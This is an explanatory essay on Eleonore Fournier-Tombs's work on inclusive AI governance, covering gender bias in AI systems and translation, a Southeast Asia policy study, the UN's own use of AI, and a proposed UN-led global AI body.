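# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs on Inclusive AI Policy and Global South Participation

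## Who is Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, and where are international AI rules made?

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs is a data scientist and policy researcher who became chief artificial intelligence (AI) officer of New York State in early 2026. She spent most of her earlier career in the United Nations system, first building statistical models and later writing about how governments should regulate AI. From late 2023 she led research for the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of outside experts who proposed ways for countries to govern AI together.

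Fournier-Tombs's thesis is that governments and international bodies should write rules for AI together with women, marginalized groups and the Global South, because these groups bear much of the harm from AI and have little say over it. Marginalized groups are people with less power or protection in a society, for example because of gender, ethnicity, disability or poverty. The Global South is a political rather than geographic grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

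The thesis combines two demands for inclusion. People within a country, such as a woman in Manila or a disabled person in Toronto, should have some influence on the AI systems that affect them. Countries such as Senegal should also have some influence on rules that today come mostly from richer states. A government can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

### From data science to AI policy

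According to her United Nations University staff profile, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs studied at McGill University, the School of Oriental and African Studies in London and the University of Toronto. In 2012 she received a UN staff award for technical work on the Rio+20 conference on sustainable development. Until 2015 she managed data for the Human Development Report Office, which publishes the UN's index of living standards.

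Fournier-Tombs wrote her doctorate, at the University of Geneva, on political conversation. In *DelibAnalysis*, Fournier-Tombs (2018) drew on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who treated reasoned public debate as a foundation of democracy, and asked whether a computer could measure the quality of such debate online. The method first gives each word in a text a weight, which is higher when the word is frequent in that text and rare in the others. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer, then classifies the quality of the discussion. A clustering algorithm groups texts with similar wording into a rough map of topics. She applied the method to exchanges between citizens and elected representatives on Facebook and blogs in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, and later, as a postdoctoral fellow at McGill, to parliamentary debates in Canada's three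 northern territories.

A tool like this can grade a conversation only among the people who joined it, so it misses anyone who stayed away or never had access. Fournier-Tombs's later work is mostly about the people it misses.

Her later work grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. From 2018 to 2020 she was a data scientist at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian coordination office, where she helped model the spread of the virus in countries already in crisis. She continued at the World Bank in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 she founded a research lab at the University of Ottawa's law faculty and shared a Canadian grant to study AI and COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali.

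The grant's premise was that countries of the Global South were importing forecasts and control measures from the North, often without checking that they suited local conditions. Pandemic PACT's funding record, *Using artificial intelligence to combat COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali*, names Sylvain Faye of Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar, not Fournier-Tombs, as principal investigator and lists a budget of about $950,000 for 2020 to 2023. An African university led the consortium, which is consistent with what the researchers were recommending to others.

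She joined United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research body, in 2022, according to a conference biography, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*. At its institute in Macau, she led a study of how AI affects women's security in Southeast Asia for UN Women. In an anniversary volume from United Nations University (2024), she described finding wide concern about social media's effect on women's safety, but also some useful tools, such as a Thai chatbot that directs survivors of sexual assault to legal and psychological help. She also led the team that wrote a 2023 report on gender-sensitive AI policy in the region.

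By the summer of 2023 she had moved to UNU's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) in New York, where she headed a programme on foresight and innovation. The Advisory Body post followed that autumn. According to UNU-CPR's announcement, she was to coordinate research support for the members while they drafted their recommendations.

Quinlan (2026), in *New York State replaces AI chief, names new chief digital officer*, reported the state appointment for the news site StateScoop on 12 January 2026, less than a year after New York had appointed the previous chief AI officer. NYU, where Fournier-Tombs teaches data science, describes the job as leading the deployment of responsible AI for the state's residents. Carnegie Council's profile page, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, still listed her in the post in November 2026. Fournier-Tombs, who is known for arguing on behalf of countries with little power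 over AI, now works for one of the richest jurisdictions in the world. The job has no bearing on whether her argument is right, and nearly all of the relevant writing predates it.

### How the two demands come apart

The clearest statement of both demands in Fournier-Tombs's own name is a paper on public health. Fournier-Tombs (2023), in *Local transplantation, adaptation, and creation of AI models for public health policy*, proposed a way to score how local an AI system is. The paper divides the life of a system into eight phases: conceptualization, data preparation, choice of algorithm and parameters, training, testing, deployment, monitoring and governance. Each phase gets one of three grades:

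- **Transplantation** (1 point): developers in a high-income country did the work without knowing how the target country would apply it, and the users have to adjust.
- **Adaptation** (2 points): the original came from abroad, but developers who know the target country changed the data, the parameters or the structure.
- **Creation** (3 points): people in the target country did the work themselves.

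A system can score between 8 and 24 on this coding. (Elsewhere in the paper the scale runs from 0 to 2 per phase, which does not change the ranking.) BlueDot, a Toronto company that forecasts the spread of disease for governments worldwide, gets the minimum in every phase. The World Food Programme's chatbot in Libya, which gave out aid information in English and Arabic, counts mostly as adaptation. South Africa's contact-tracing app scores 18. It gets the minimum in the first three phases because Google and Apple designed the underlying framework, and the maximum in the other five because the government ran them.

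These are rough estimates from public documents, and three short cases cannot show that a higher score leads to better public health. In South Africa, few people used the app even though the country had a good deal of control over the system. Fournier-Tombs cites research that attributes the low use to worries about privacy, data governance and human rights, along with practical problems such as Bluetooth draining the batteries of older phones.

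The paper's recommendations allow for this because they include two separate principles for building systems locally from the start. Decentralization, which addresses the demand about countries, requires what Fournier-Tombs calls "a rebalancing of geopolitical power and resources", with more research and investment in the Global South. Pluralism, which mainly addresses the demand about people, requires developers of varied gender, ethnicity, nationality and ability. The paper does not cover what to do when these demands conflict, for instance when a government wants control over AI so that it can watch its own citizens more closely.

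Fournier-Tombs also places AI in a longer history of exported economic and legal models. Her main comparison is with the International Monetary Fund and World Bank loan programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, which made credit conditional on reforms that economists in the United States had designed. She relies mostly on critics of those programmes, and economists still disagree about how much of the later hardship they caused. Her comparison with legal systems bears more directly on AI rules. France helped its former colonies in West Africa set up legal systems on the French pattern, which critics later faulted for ignoring local cultures and languages. AI rules can be exported too, just as software can, and whether they are similarly foreign to the countries that adopt them depends a good deal on who took part in writing them.

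### Where international AI rules come from

No single body makes international rules for AI. States write treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. UN agencies issue ethical recommendations, which are not binding but give legislators a text to work from. Engineers and companies agree on technical standards for how to build, test or document a system. These standards are usually voluntary unless a law adopts them. Groups of like-minded governments publish principles and joint statements. Membership and voting differ in each case.

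| Forum | What it produces | Who sits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe (AI convention) | A treaty | European member states, plus other states by invitation | Member states vote; invited states negotiate without a vote |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Ethical recommendations | Member states, with observers | Member states, one vote each |
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions, which are not binding | All 193 UN member states, with observers | Member states, one vote each |
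| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Technical standards | Member states, plus companies and universities that pay to join | Companies help to draft standards; only states vote at the governing conferences |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Technical standards | One national standards body per country | National bodies with full membership |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Technical standards | Individual engineers and companies | The individuals or companies that join the ballot on a standard |
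| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Principles and policy guidance | Mostly high-income states, with advisory groups for business and trade unions | Member states, by consensus |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Joint statements | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union | No formal vote; the governments agree a text |

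A country such as Senegal has the same vote as any other member in the UN General Assembly and at UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It has no seat at the G7. It can take part in ISO through its national standards body, but committee work runs for years, and a formal vote is less useful to a country that cannot find experts to follow the work and pay for them to attend.

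The venues rank differently on the demand about people. In the General Assembly, governments speak for whole populations, whether or not they consulted them, and nobody votes on behalf of women or an ethnic minority. At IEEE, by contrast, a software engineer in Dakar can join and vote on a standard as an individual, although Senegal as a state has no vote. But that route is open mainly to people with technical training and time to spare, and large companies have far more of both.

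Standards deserve particular attention because they are easy to overlook and now numerous. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 3 AI standards from ITU, IEEE, ISO and IEC in 2018, and 117 by the middle of 2024. It also noted that the standards bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". Deciding what counts as a fair system in a test is a decision about values, even if the document looks like engineering.

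Larger forums also adopt texts from smaller ones. The OECD adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and a month later the G20, a wider group of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from them. China, India, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so they endorsed wording from a body where they had no vote. In Fournier-Tombs's terms, this looks more like transplantation than creation, although those governments were free to refuse, and a short list of principles leaves each country plenty of room to decide how to apply them.

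The UN has since added two forums for AI: a Scientific Panel that assesses evidence for governments, and a Global Dialogue open to every member state. Both came from proposals by the Advisory Body, which could not make rules itself. The UN chose the body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations and gave them a year from 26 October 2023 to make recommendations.

### Whose claims are whose

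Fournier-Tombs wrote much of her work with others, so it is easy to credit her with too much. She is the sole author of the doctoral thesis and the public health paper, so the claims in both are hers, although the paper uses "we" throughout.

A team wrote *Gender-Sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia*. UNU Macau credits Fournier-Tombs with leading it and names JeongHyun Lee, Arthit Suriyawongkul and Preeti Raghunath among the other writers. UNU Macau submitted the report to ITU's regional office as part of a project funded by Australia's foreign ministry. The report was therefore commissioned, and its findings and proposals are the team's, though neither fact discredits the findings.

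The same goes for "A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence", the 2023 technical note that contains the most detailed plan for a new international body. Fournier-Tombs wrote it with Siddiqui, Castets-Renard and Ndior, and nothing in it shows which ideas came from which author, so its proposals belong to all four.

The Advisory Body's report is a less direct source for Fournier-Tombs's views, and it would be a mistake to quote it as her opinion. The members took part in a personal capacity and described the text as a majority consensus, adding that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Fournier-Tombs was not a member. She coordinated research for the people who decided what the report would say, and a research lead may well supply evidence for a recommendation that she would not have made.

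The overlap between the report and her earlier writing is hard to interpret. UNU published the technical note on 17 October 2023, nine days before the Advisory Body's term began, so the note cannot have drawn on the Body's deliberations. The note may have influenced the report, but proposals for a UN forum on AI were already common by then, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that it did.

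## What evidence does Fournier-Tombs give that AI policy overlooks women?

Most of the evidence is in the 2023 report on Southeast Asia by the team that Fournier-Tombs led. The report claims that AI systems can treat women worse than men, portray them in narrow roles or leave them out, and that governments writing AI strategies have barely dealt with these problems. The second claim has better support because the team could read the strategies directly, whereas for the harms they relied mostly on well-known cases from the United States.

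### Three risks and a treaty

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues sort the risks to women into discrimination, stereotyping and exclusion. A system discriminates when it gives someone a worse outcome because of the group she belongs to, usually because it learned from past data. Amazon's recruitment tool, for example, learned from ten years of CVs that came mostly from men, and it disadvantaged CVs that mentioned a women's team or a women's college. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues write that the tool removed these candidates. Jelena Cupać, a researcher in Berlin who studies global governance, gives a milder account in *The Gender Code* (2025), where she writes that the tool was experimental and penalized such CVs, and that Amazon abandoned it.

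Two of the team's other examples are weaker than they look. Citing a 2019 magazine article, they report that Apple's credit card offered men up to ten times more credit than comparable women. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. They also write that face recognition software was up to 35% more likely to identify women falsely. The study they cite, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested whether software could tell women's faces from men's, which is a different task from recognizing a particular person. The 35% was roughly the highest error rate for darker-skinned women. That error rate is a serious failure, but it does not measure how often a border camera would mistake one woman for another.

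Stereotyping arises partly because companies deliberately give voice assistants female names and voices, and partly because language models pick up associations from text without anyone intending it. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the surrounding words, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If the text mostly pairs women with nursing and men with architecture, the vectors will too, and any chatbot or translator that uses them may repeat those associations.

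Exclusion covers both the shortage of women who build AI and women's unequal share of its benefits. The team cites a World Economic Forum estimate that women make up about 26% of AI workers worldwide. Women can be excluded even without a biased algorithm. For example, Thailand's government offers farmers cheap loans for sensors and drones, but women there may fall behind because they find it harder to borrow.

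All four countries in the study are parties to the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women. The team states that the three risks go against the convention but does not work through its articles. The text of the treaty supports this claim fairly well. Under Article 1, a distinction counts as discrimination if either its purpose or its effect is to impair women's rights, so accidental bias can qualify. Article 5 commits states to countering stereotyped roles, and Articles 7 and 11 cover public life and employment. The convention binds states, not software companies, but Article 2 requires states to act against discrimination by enterprises.

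### Ten sentences about "ta"

The report's only direct test of AI systems comes from a separate study by Fournier-Tombs and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Spoken Mandarin has one word, "ta", for "he" and "she". Chinese characters distinguish the two, but Pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, does not. In March 2021 the researchers put ten Pinyin sentences into Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing Translator and recorded the English pronoun in each translation.

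| What "ta" is or does | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Is investing | He | He |
| Is a philosopher | He | He |
| Is a programmer | He | Incorrect translation |
| Is a secretary | She | He |
| Is a captain | He | No translation |
| Is doing laundry | She | He |
| Is taking care of children | She | He |
| Is working | He | He |
| Is driving | He | He |
| Is dancing | She | He |

Microsoft's system defaulted to "he" in all eight usable translations, even for the secretary and the person doing laundry. Google's system chose pronouns according to traditional gender roles.

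Chance is not a good explanation for either pattern, even with so few sentences. A system that chose pronouns by coin toss would produce eight out of eight "he" once in 256 tries. If Google's system had scattered its four uses of "she" at random over the ten sentences, they would have fallen on exactly these four once in 210 tries. (That second figure assumes the researchers had decided in advance which sentences counted as feminine, and dancing is not an obvious choice.)

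The researchers also picked the test sentences themselves, so the results can't show how often the software gets gender wrong in ordinary use. Most people would enter Chinese characters, which usually reveal the gender. The test does show that two popular products guessed at missing information without telling the user.

The result was already known in 2021. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), by Prates, Avelar and Lamb, had covered twelve languages with genderless pronouns, including Chinese, and found a strong male default in Google Translate. The software has changed a great deal since then, so both studies are out of date.

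Newer systems still favor masculine forms, although most recent tests involve a different task, translating from English into languages that mark gender. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) gave ambiguous English sentences to translation systems and language models and found male defaults in Greek, German and Spanish, with more exceptions in Dutch. Ngo, Li and Sakaguchi, in *Towards Equitable Translation*, tested ten language models on sentences in which a speaker states a nationality, and most produced masculine forms more often than feminine ones. The closest match to the 2021 test is *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, which used 175 sentences, some from a gender-neutral language, and found that both systems tended to default to masculine forms. English speakers can deliberately leave gender open by writing "they" for one person, but in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation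 Strategies in Practice* (2025) only a handful of systems responded with neutral wording.

There has been some progress. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that the type of model behind most chatbots was generally no better on gender than older designs, but that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the male default. Hackenbuchner and colleagues got more varied translations by asking the models for alternatives. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) used a language model to correct English-to-Ukrainian translations, which restored female forms to nearly their share in the original. It is less clear how well such fixes work in smaller languages. Most test sets are designed for English, according to *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which introduced two for Basque.

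### What the team found in four countries

The Southeast Asia study ran from March to September 2022 in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. Researchers held 23 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people from government, business, universities and civil society. Local researchers summarized and coded the interviews, and the lead researcher then compared them with a catalogue of AI uses and policies. The team discussed its results with interviewees and officials at workshops.

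The study used 23 interviews across four countries and four sectors, with the fewest in the Philippines. That works out to one or two for each combination of country and sector, which is enough to collect concerns but not to establish, for example, what Malaysian companies think. Many interviewees knew only of pilot projects and could not name a fully deployed system, especially in government. The study is therefore mostly about what could go wrong and does not measure how much harm AI has done to women in the region.

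The finding on national strategies is firmer. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had plans that were mainly about growth and technical capacity, and Thailand had a separate ethics guideline as well. The documents tend to endorse fairness or ethics in general terms, but none has a section on gender. Nor did the team see any effort to assess the effects of new systems on women or other groups. (They are inconsistent on one detail: they write in the summary that all four countries' strategies mention gender, and in the chapter on the Philippines that its roadmap does not yet include it.)

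A government that omits gender from its AI roadmap may still address it in other policies. The Philippines ranked 19th in the world for gender equality in the World Economic Forum's 2022 index and had a national plan for women's empowerment with measurable targets, but its AI roadmap had no connection to that plan.

International documents had much the same gap, and it has lasted. Cupać searched the main ones for explicit references to gender and for broader principles, such as non-discrimination, that would cover it. The OECD's AI principles, amended in 2024, still mention gender only once, in a list of inequalities to reduce. The two texts the G7 adopted in 2023 for developers of advanced AI do not mention it. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is the main exception, with a full section on gender, as the Southeast Asia team had already pointed out.

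Cupać sees a shift towards explicit provisions on gender, but also weak enforcement and little attention to women who face several kinds of discrimination at once. Counting mentions of women is a crude measure, since a general ban on discrimination protects women without naming them, while UNESCO's detailed section isn't binding. Cupać's study covers international texts, so it can't show whether the four Southeast Asian governments have improved their strategies since 2022.

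### Ride-hailing in Indonesia and hiring in the Philippines

Gojek and Grab, the two largest ride-hailing services in Southeast Asia, match passengers with drivers who use their own vehicles. From 2018, many Indonesian women reported harassment by drivers, and in 2019 local media reported that a motorcycle driver had kidnapped a passenger. Women campaigned on social media, the transport ministry issued a regulation requiring drivers to protect passengers, and the companies sought help from Indonesia's women's commission. The companies then added emergency buttons, trip sharing with friends, and face recognition. Gojek drivers must take a selfie when they log in and accept a ride, and software checks that the face matches the registered driver.

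Fournier-Tombs and colleagues present the selfie rule as AI that makes women safer. It probably does stop some strangers from driving on a borrowed account. But they also note that women reported harassment by drivers whose names were known, and a face check would not stop a registered driver from assaulting a passenger. They give no figures on assaults before and after the change. Their source for the rule is a 2019 *Vice* article headlined "In Indonesia, ride-hailing apps fail to adequately address sexual abuse". The case is better evidence that women who had no role in building the apps got the companies to change them.

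The hiring case concerns MetroCity AI, a start-up from an incubator at the University of the Philippines. Its software first screens CVs and filters out applicants it classes as unqualified. The remaining applicants record video answers to questions about their skills, behaviour and cultural fit, and the software assesses how well the answers suit the employer. The team warns that such a tool might give lower scores to women of child-bearing age or people who speak other languages, and recommends a compulsory gender-impact assessment and certification before anyone uses it.

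The team did not test the software and bases its concern on the comparison with Amazon. The comparison is reasonable, since women make up no more than 30% of engineering and technology graduates in the Philippines, and past hiring data may well be skewed in the same way. One Indonesian interviewee noted that human recruiters discriminate too. An assessment would therefore need to compare the software with the recruiters it replaces, but the team's proposed procedure does not include this.

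### The four recommendations

The team wants each country to set up a committee or task force, with a named chair or lead institution, to examine high-risk uses of AI. The committee would start from the list in the European Union's draft AI Act, which includes hiring, policing and border control, and add local uses such as driver verification and smart farming. This is adaptation in the sense used in Fournier-Tombs's public health paper. For each system, assessors would identify the people affected and the vulnerable groups among them, estimate the harm, describe how to reduce it and submit the analysis for certification. If the risk was too high, they could recommend a solution without AI.

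Governments would also write a guideline on gender and AI, or add a gender module to an existing ethics guideline. They would model it on UNICEF's guidance on AI for children, which explains the risks and opportunities for one group in detail.

The third recommendation is that countries develop national technical standards on safety, share them across Southeast Asia and eventually harmonize them. The standards would cover every stage of a system's life. Developers would separate data by gender, remove parameters known to produce stereotypes of women, and keep testing after release, and women would have a safe channel for reporting discrimination. The most concrete idea is a shared test set that reflects the region's gender and demographic mix, which would help countries that can't afford to build their own.

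Removing suspect parameters may do little on its own. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023) describes an experiment with software that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Researchers applied three kinds of correction for bias, and some bias remained after all of them. For example, the software associated the word "empowerment" with women and was less likely to classify a female surgeon as a surgeon if she used it. The corrections mainly helped women who wrote like men. A standard based only on average results for women and men could miss this.

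The last recommendation is to invest in women's participation through professional networks, training, funding for women-led companies, and support for women in AI policymaking. The team sets no budget or target for these measures.

### What *Gender Reboot* adds

Training more women may not be enough if they don't have time to use what they learn. Fournier-Tombs (2023) discusses this form of exclusion in *Gender Reboot*, which combines interviews with her own experience of raising small children during the pandemic. Its chapters cover unpaid work, leadership, sport, safety, body image and education, so AI is only part of the subject.

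On the We Are PoWEr Podcast episode *AI, Gender Roles, and the Future of Equality with Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, Fournier-Tombs said that she had looked after a baby and a four-year-old during the day and forecast the spread of COVID-19 at night, and had become angry at how little time she had for the work. She argues that women will not take a full part in technology until men do more of the caring, and that men face barriers of their own. One of her examples is a male midwife, by her account the only one in Quebec, who struggled to be accepted by patients.

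The book's evidence is largely personal, but the Southeast Asia report has figures that fit the argument. In the Philippines in 2015, about 93% of male science and technology graduates were in the labour force, compared with 73% of female graduates. Women's participation dropped after the age of 25, when many marry, and again at 35, a pattern that childcare might change but a scholarship would not.

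In the same interview, Fournier-Tombs said that generative AI had made stereotyping much worse since she wrote the book, and that people who keep seeing stereotyped text and images start to believe them. This is plausible, but she cited no measurements of the effect.

### Would more women mean less bias?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that systems would be less biased if more women built and regulated them. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues write only that "many have argued" this about development, citing the book *Data Feminism*. They also note that Amazon had the lowest share of women programmers among the large American software companies. This suggests a link, but one company and one faulty tool cannot establish a cause. Cupać makes the same connection and also relies on other people's work.

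A large experiment gives some support to each side. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the data, incentives and reminders the engineers received. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, and they found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from men's and women's algorithms improved the results.

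This is evidence against expecting any individual woman to produce a fairer system, and modest evidence for mixed teams. But because the researchers set the task, the experiment can't test part of Fournier-Tombs's argument in the podcast, which is that women would choose to build different things, such as tools for women's health or for survivors of domestic violence.

Guèvremont and Brin's *Intelligence artificielle, culture et médias* (2024), which contains the published version of Fournier-Tombs and Castets-Renard's study, also includes work on cultural diversity by Iris Richer and Clémence Varin. They argue that diversity among designers is not enough and that it has to appear in what the systems produce. If they are right, the impact assessments and test sets matter more for reducing bias than the number of women on a team. The investment in women's careers would still be worth making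 because AI jobs pay well and carry influence.

The evidence on policymaking is stronger, though it comes from outside AI. India reserved a third of village council head posts for women, in councils chosen at random. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and found that leaders invested more in what people of their own gender needed, which for women included drinking water. This finding may not apply to AI policy, because AI policy is more technical than village water supply and women on AI advisory committees usually don't control a budget, as the council heads did.

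## How would Fournier-Tombs give excluded countries and groups a say?

Fournier-Tombs's proposals for international institutions began with *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI* (2021), an article that The Next Web republished from The Conversation. In it, she argued that the UN needs binding rules for the AI its own agencies use. Two years later, she and three co-authors described how a UN-led body could make AI rules for everyone else. Every country would have a vote, and groups representing marginalized people would have a right to contribute.

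### Rules for the UN's own AI

The 2021 argument starts from the lack of specific legal rules on how UN agencies may use AI. The European Commission had just proposed what became the EU's AI Act, but it would not apply to international organizations. Only international law governs the UN, and it had no such rules. Yet agencies were using AI and biometrics on people who could hardly refuse. The UN's refugee agency had a biometric database covering 7.1 million refugees, and the World Food Programme (WFP) used biometric identification to distribute aid, which drew criticism in Yemen in 2019.

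The agencies did have some guidance, such as the UN humanitarian office's peer review framework for predictive models. It came from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, where Fournier-Tombs had worked. She called such tools "merely best practices with no means of enforcement". She wanted something closer to the Commission's draft, under which developers of a high-risk system must get authorization before releasing it, as they would for a new drug. They have to describe the data and models and explain how they have dealt with accuracy, privacy and discrimination.

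Fournier-Tombs thought that this would also help the UN's data scientists, who would no longer have to defend each tool on their own. Her example was Jetson, a refugee agency tool for predicting the arrival of displaced people at camps in Somalia, which had apparently not been updated since 2019. She suggested that it would not enter regular use without some form of certification. She may be right, but tools also lapse because the money runs out or the forecasts are not useful, and she gave no evidence of why Jetson did.

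She also pointed to the WFP's 2019 agreement with the American data analytics company Palantir, which she valued at $45 million. According to Global Digital Justice Forum's *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), an open letter from campaigners, this was the reported value of a "pro bono" agreement. Her figure of $20 billion for Palantir's 2014 contract with the US immigration agency cannot be right, since the company's revenue from all customers in 2020 was only about $1.1 billion.

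Her underlying concern has held up better. The campaigners cite a leaked WFP audit from August 2025, which found that the agency had not adequately addressed privacy concerns about its Palantir-based logistics system. They write that the WFP nevertheless renewed the contract for five years in July 2026. The campaigners want the partnership to end, but Kimery's (2026) *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* also reports on the audit's privacy concerns and on the lack of a settled exit strategy.

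The UN has mostly taken a softer approach than Fournier-Tombs wanted. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021), published two months before her article, recommended that the UN write its own principles and choose a standard way to assess systems against them, such as Canada's 60-question impact assessment. UN agencies endorsed ethical principles in 2022 and decided in 2023 to set up a task force on a common framework, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *artificial intelligence* page. The UN's spokesperson said in November 2026 that the organization always keeps "a human in the loop" and is still working out how best to use AI, as quoted in Deen's *Artificial Intelligence at the UN* (2026).

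Binding rules, if enforced, would protect refugees better than principles. But rules alone would not give refugees any influence over the systems, and the 2021 article does not propose a role for refugees.

### The case for UN leadership

*A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) widens the focus from the UN's own AI to AI worldwide. This technical note develops a recommendation from the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Multilateralism Board), a UN group separate from the Advisory Body on AI. The Multilateralism Board had asked governments to agree on a timeline for common global standards. The note also draws on a July 2023 workshop with more than 30 academics and UN specialists.

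The authors argue that states can't regulate AI alone because its risks cross borders. One example is a deadly 2022 attack on UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which observers blamed partly on online disinformation. This supports international cooperation, but not necessarily through the UN, since like-minded governments can also cooperate among themselves. The authors favor the UN in particular because it has 193 member states and because AI's risks overlap with the UN's existing work on development, human rights and peace.

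They also argue from inequality. A few major players in the Global North hold most of the infrastructure and skills for AI, while leading AI companies rely on vulnerable and poorly paid data labellers in the Global South, who tag images and text so that models can learn from them. The authors cite no wages or worker numbers. They want global governance to protect these workers and help more of them move into skilled jobs.

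Their model is Connected Women, a social enterprise in the Philippines that trains women in AI skills and helps them find remote work. It had awarded 1,046 scholarships since 2020, and 20 per cent of graduates found work immediately, which would be about 209 women if every scholarship holder graduated. The scholarship and employment figures come from Connected Women, which had a staff member at the workshop, and there is no comparison with similar women who did not take the course. The training is mainly in data annotation, which Fournier-Tombs and colleagues describe elsewhere in the note as poorly paid. They do not report what the women earn, so it is unclear whether the programme offers a way out of low pay.

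Their last main argument is practical. Regional organizations such as the African Union are developing their own approaches to AI and may oppose global rules that ignore their priorities. This argument may well have come from Valère Ndior, a law professor in Brest and one of the four authors. In *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture*, a paper responding to an earlier version of the note, Ndior (2023) makes the same point in similar words. He adds that a global body would lack legitimacy if it left out Global South states or civil society, and that states would then fall back on regional rules or set up rival forums.

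I find this the most persuasive argument for including the Global South because it should also matter to governments that don't care about fairness. But it is a prediction, and it applies best to states with a regional alternative.

### The building blocks

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues analyze three existing bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and list 13 components that governments could reuse for AI, but they do not draft a charter.

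The main legal component is a convention, a binding treaty setting out broad principles and obligations. It would build on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Working groups would regularly revise more specific standards and protocols under the convention, for example on labour or hardware, so that governments would not have to renegotiate the treaty whenever the technology changed. Scientists would write assessments of AI and its risks about once a year or more often, whereas the IPCC's major reports take five to seven years. Capacity development would help member states acquire computing equipment, connectivity and skills.

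Governments would hold most of the power over these outputs. An assembly of all member states would meet every one to three years, vote on some decisions and elect a governing council. The council would meet more often and approve recommendations from a technical commission, which could divide into groups by topic. Regional commissions would take the lead in putting the rules into practice. A secretariat would run the organization. One mechanism would link it to other UN agencies, and another would link it to the human rights system and might also receive complaints.

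The council would matter a great deal because it could take some decisions without the assembly. Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors give 36 members for ICAO's council and 35 for the IAEA's board, so a council of that size would seat fewer than one in five UN members at a time. They want the assembly to elect it with rotation and a geographic balance. But both models also favour powerful states. ICAO reserves a group of seats for states of chief importance in air transport, and the IAEA's outgoing board chooses more than a third of the next board's members, largely for their advanced nuclear technology. If governments copied these rules for AI, the leading AI powers would have near-permanent seats.

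Outside groups would take part as invited organizations. These could be companies, international bodies or civil society groups, especially groups that represent marginalized people, the Global South and human rights defenders. They would apply to join a list. Those on the list could attend meetings as contributors, a stronger role than observer, but could not vote.

### A standard for hiring software

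Suppose, as an invented example, that a women's group in Manila finds that a popular hiring program marks down applicants with gaps in their CVs, which hurts women who have taken time off to raise children. The group wants a global standard that requires vendors to compare a hiring program's results for women and men before selling it. The new body would probably cover hiring, since employment is one of the eight high-risk uses in the EU's draft AI Act, which the authors treat as a useful starting point. Their outline doesn't fix the order of the steps, so the sequence below is one plausible reading.

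| Step | What happens | Who speaks | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The women's group reports the problem to the human rights mechanism or a regional commission | The women's group | Nobody |
| Assessment | Researchers study how common the problem is | Scientists | Nobody |
| Consultation | The new body asks companies and civil society what a standard should cover | Participants chosen under diversity quotas | Nobody |
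| Drafting | A working group of the technical commission writes the standard | Commission members, with the women's group and software companies if invited | Commission members, if they vote at all |
| Approval | The governing council accepts the draft or sends it back | Council members and invited organizations | About 35 states |
| Adoption | The assembly decides, if the council does not settle the matter itself | All member states and invited organizations | All member states |
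| Use | A regional commission helps governments apply the standard | Governments and regional bodies | National legislatures, if they make it law |

The Philippines has no seat at the G7, but it would have a vote in the assembly, as the United States would. About two thirds of UN members belong to the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, so they could often win majority votes if they agreed. The authors suggest that rule-making may have to move beyond consensus, which would make such majorities more useful. However, a majority cannot make the United States or China ratify a convention.

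The design does more for excluded countries than for excluded people within them. The women's group can speak at nearly every stage but never votes. If the Philippine government decides the standard would hurt its outsourcing industry, it will cast the country's new vote against the standard the group asked for.

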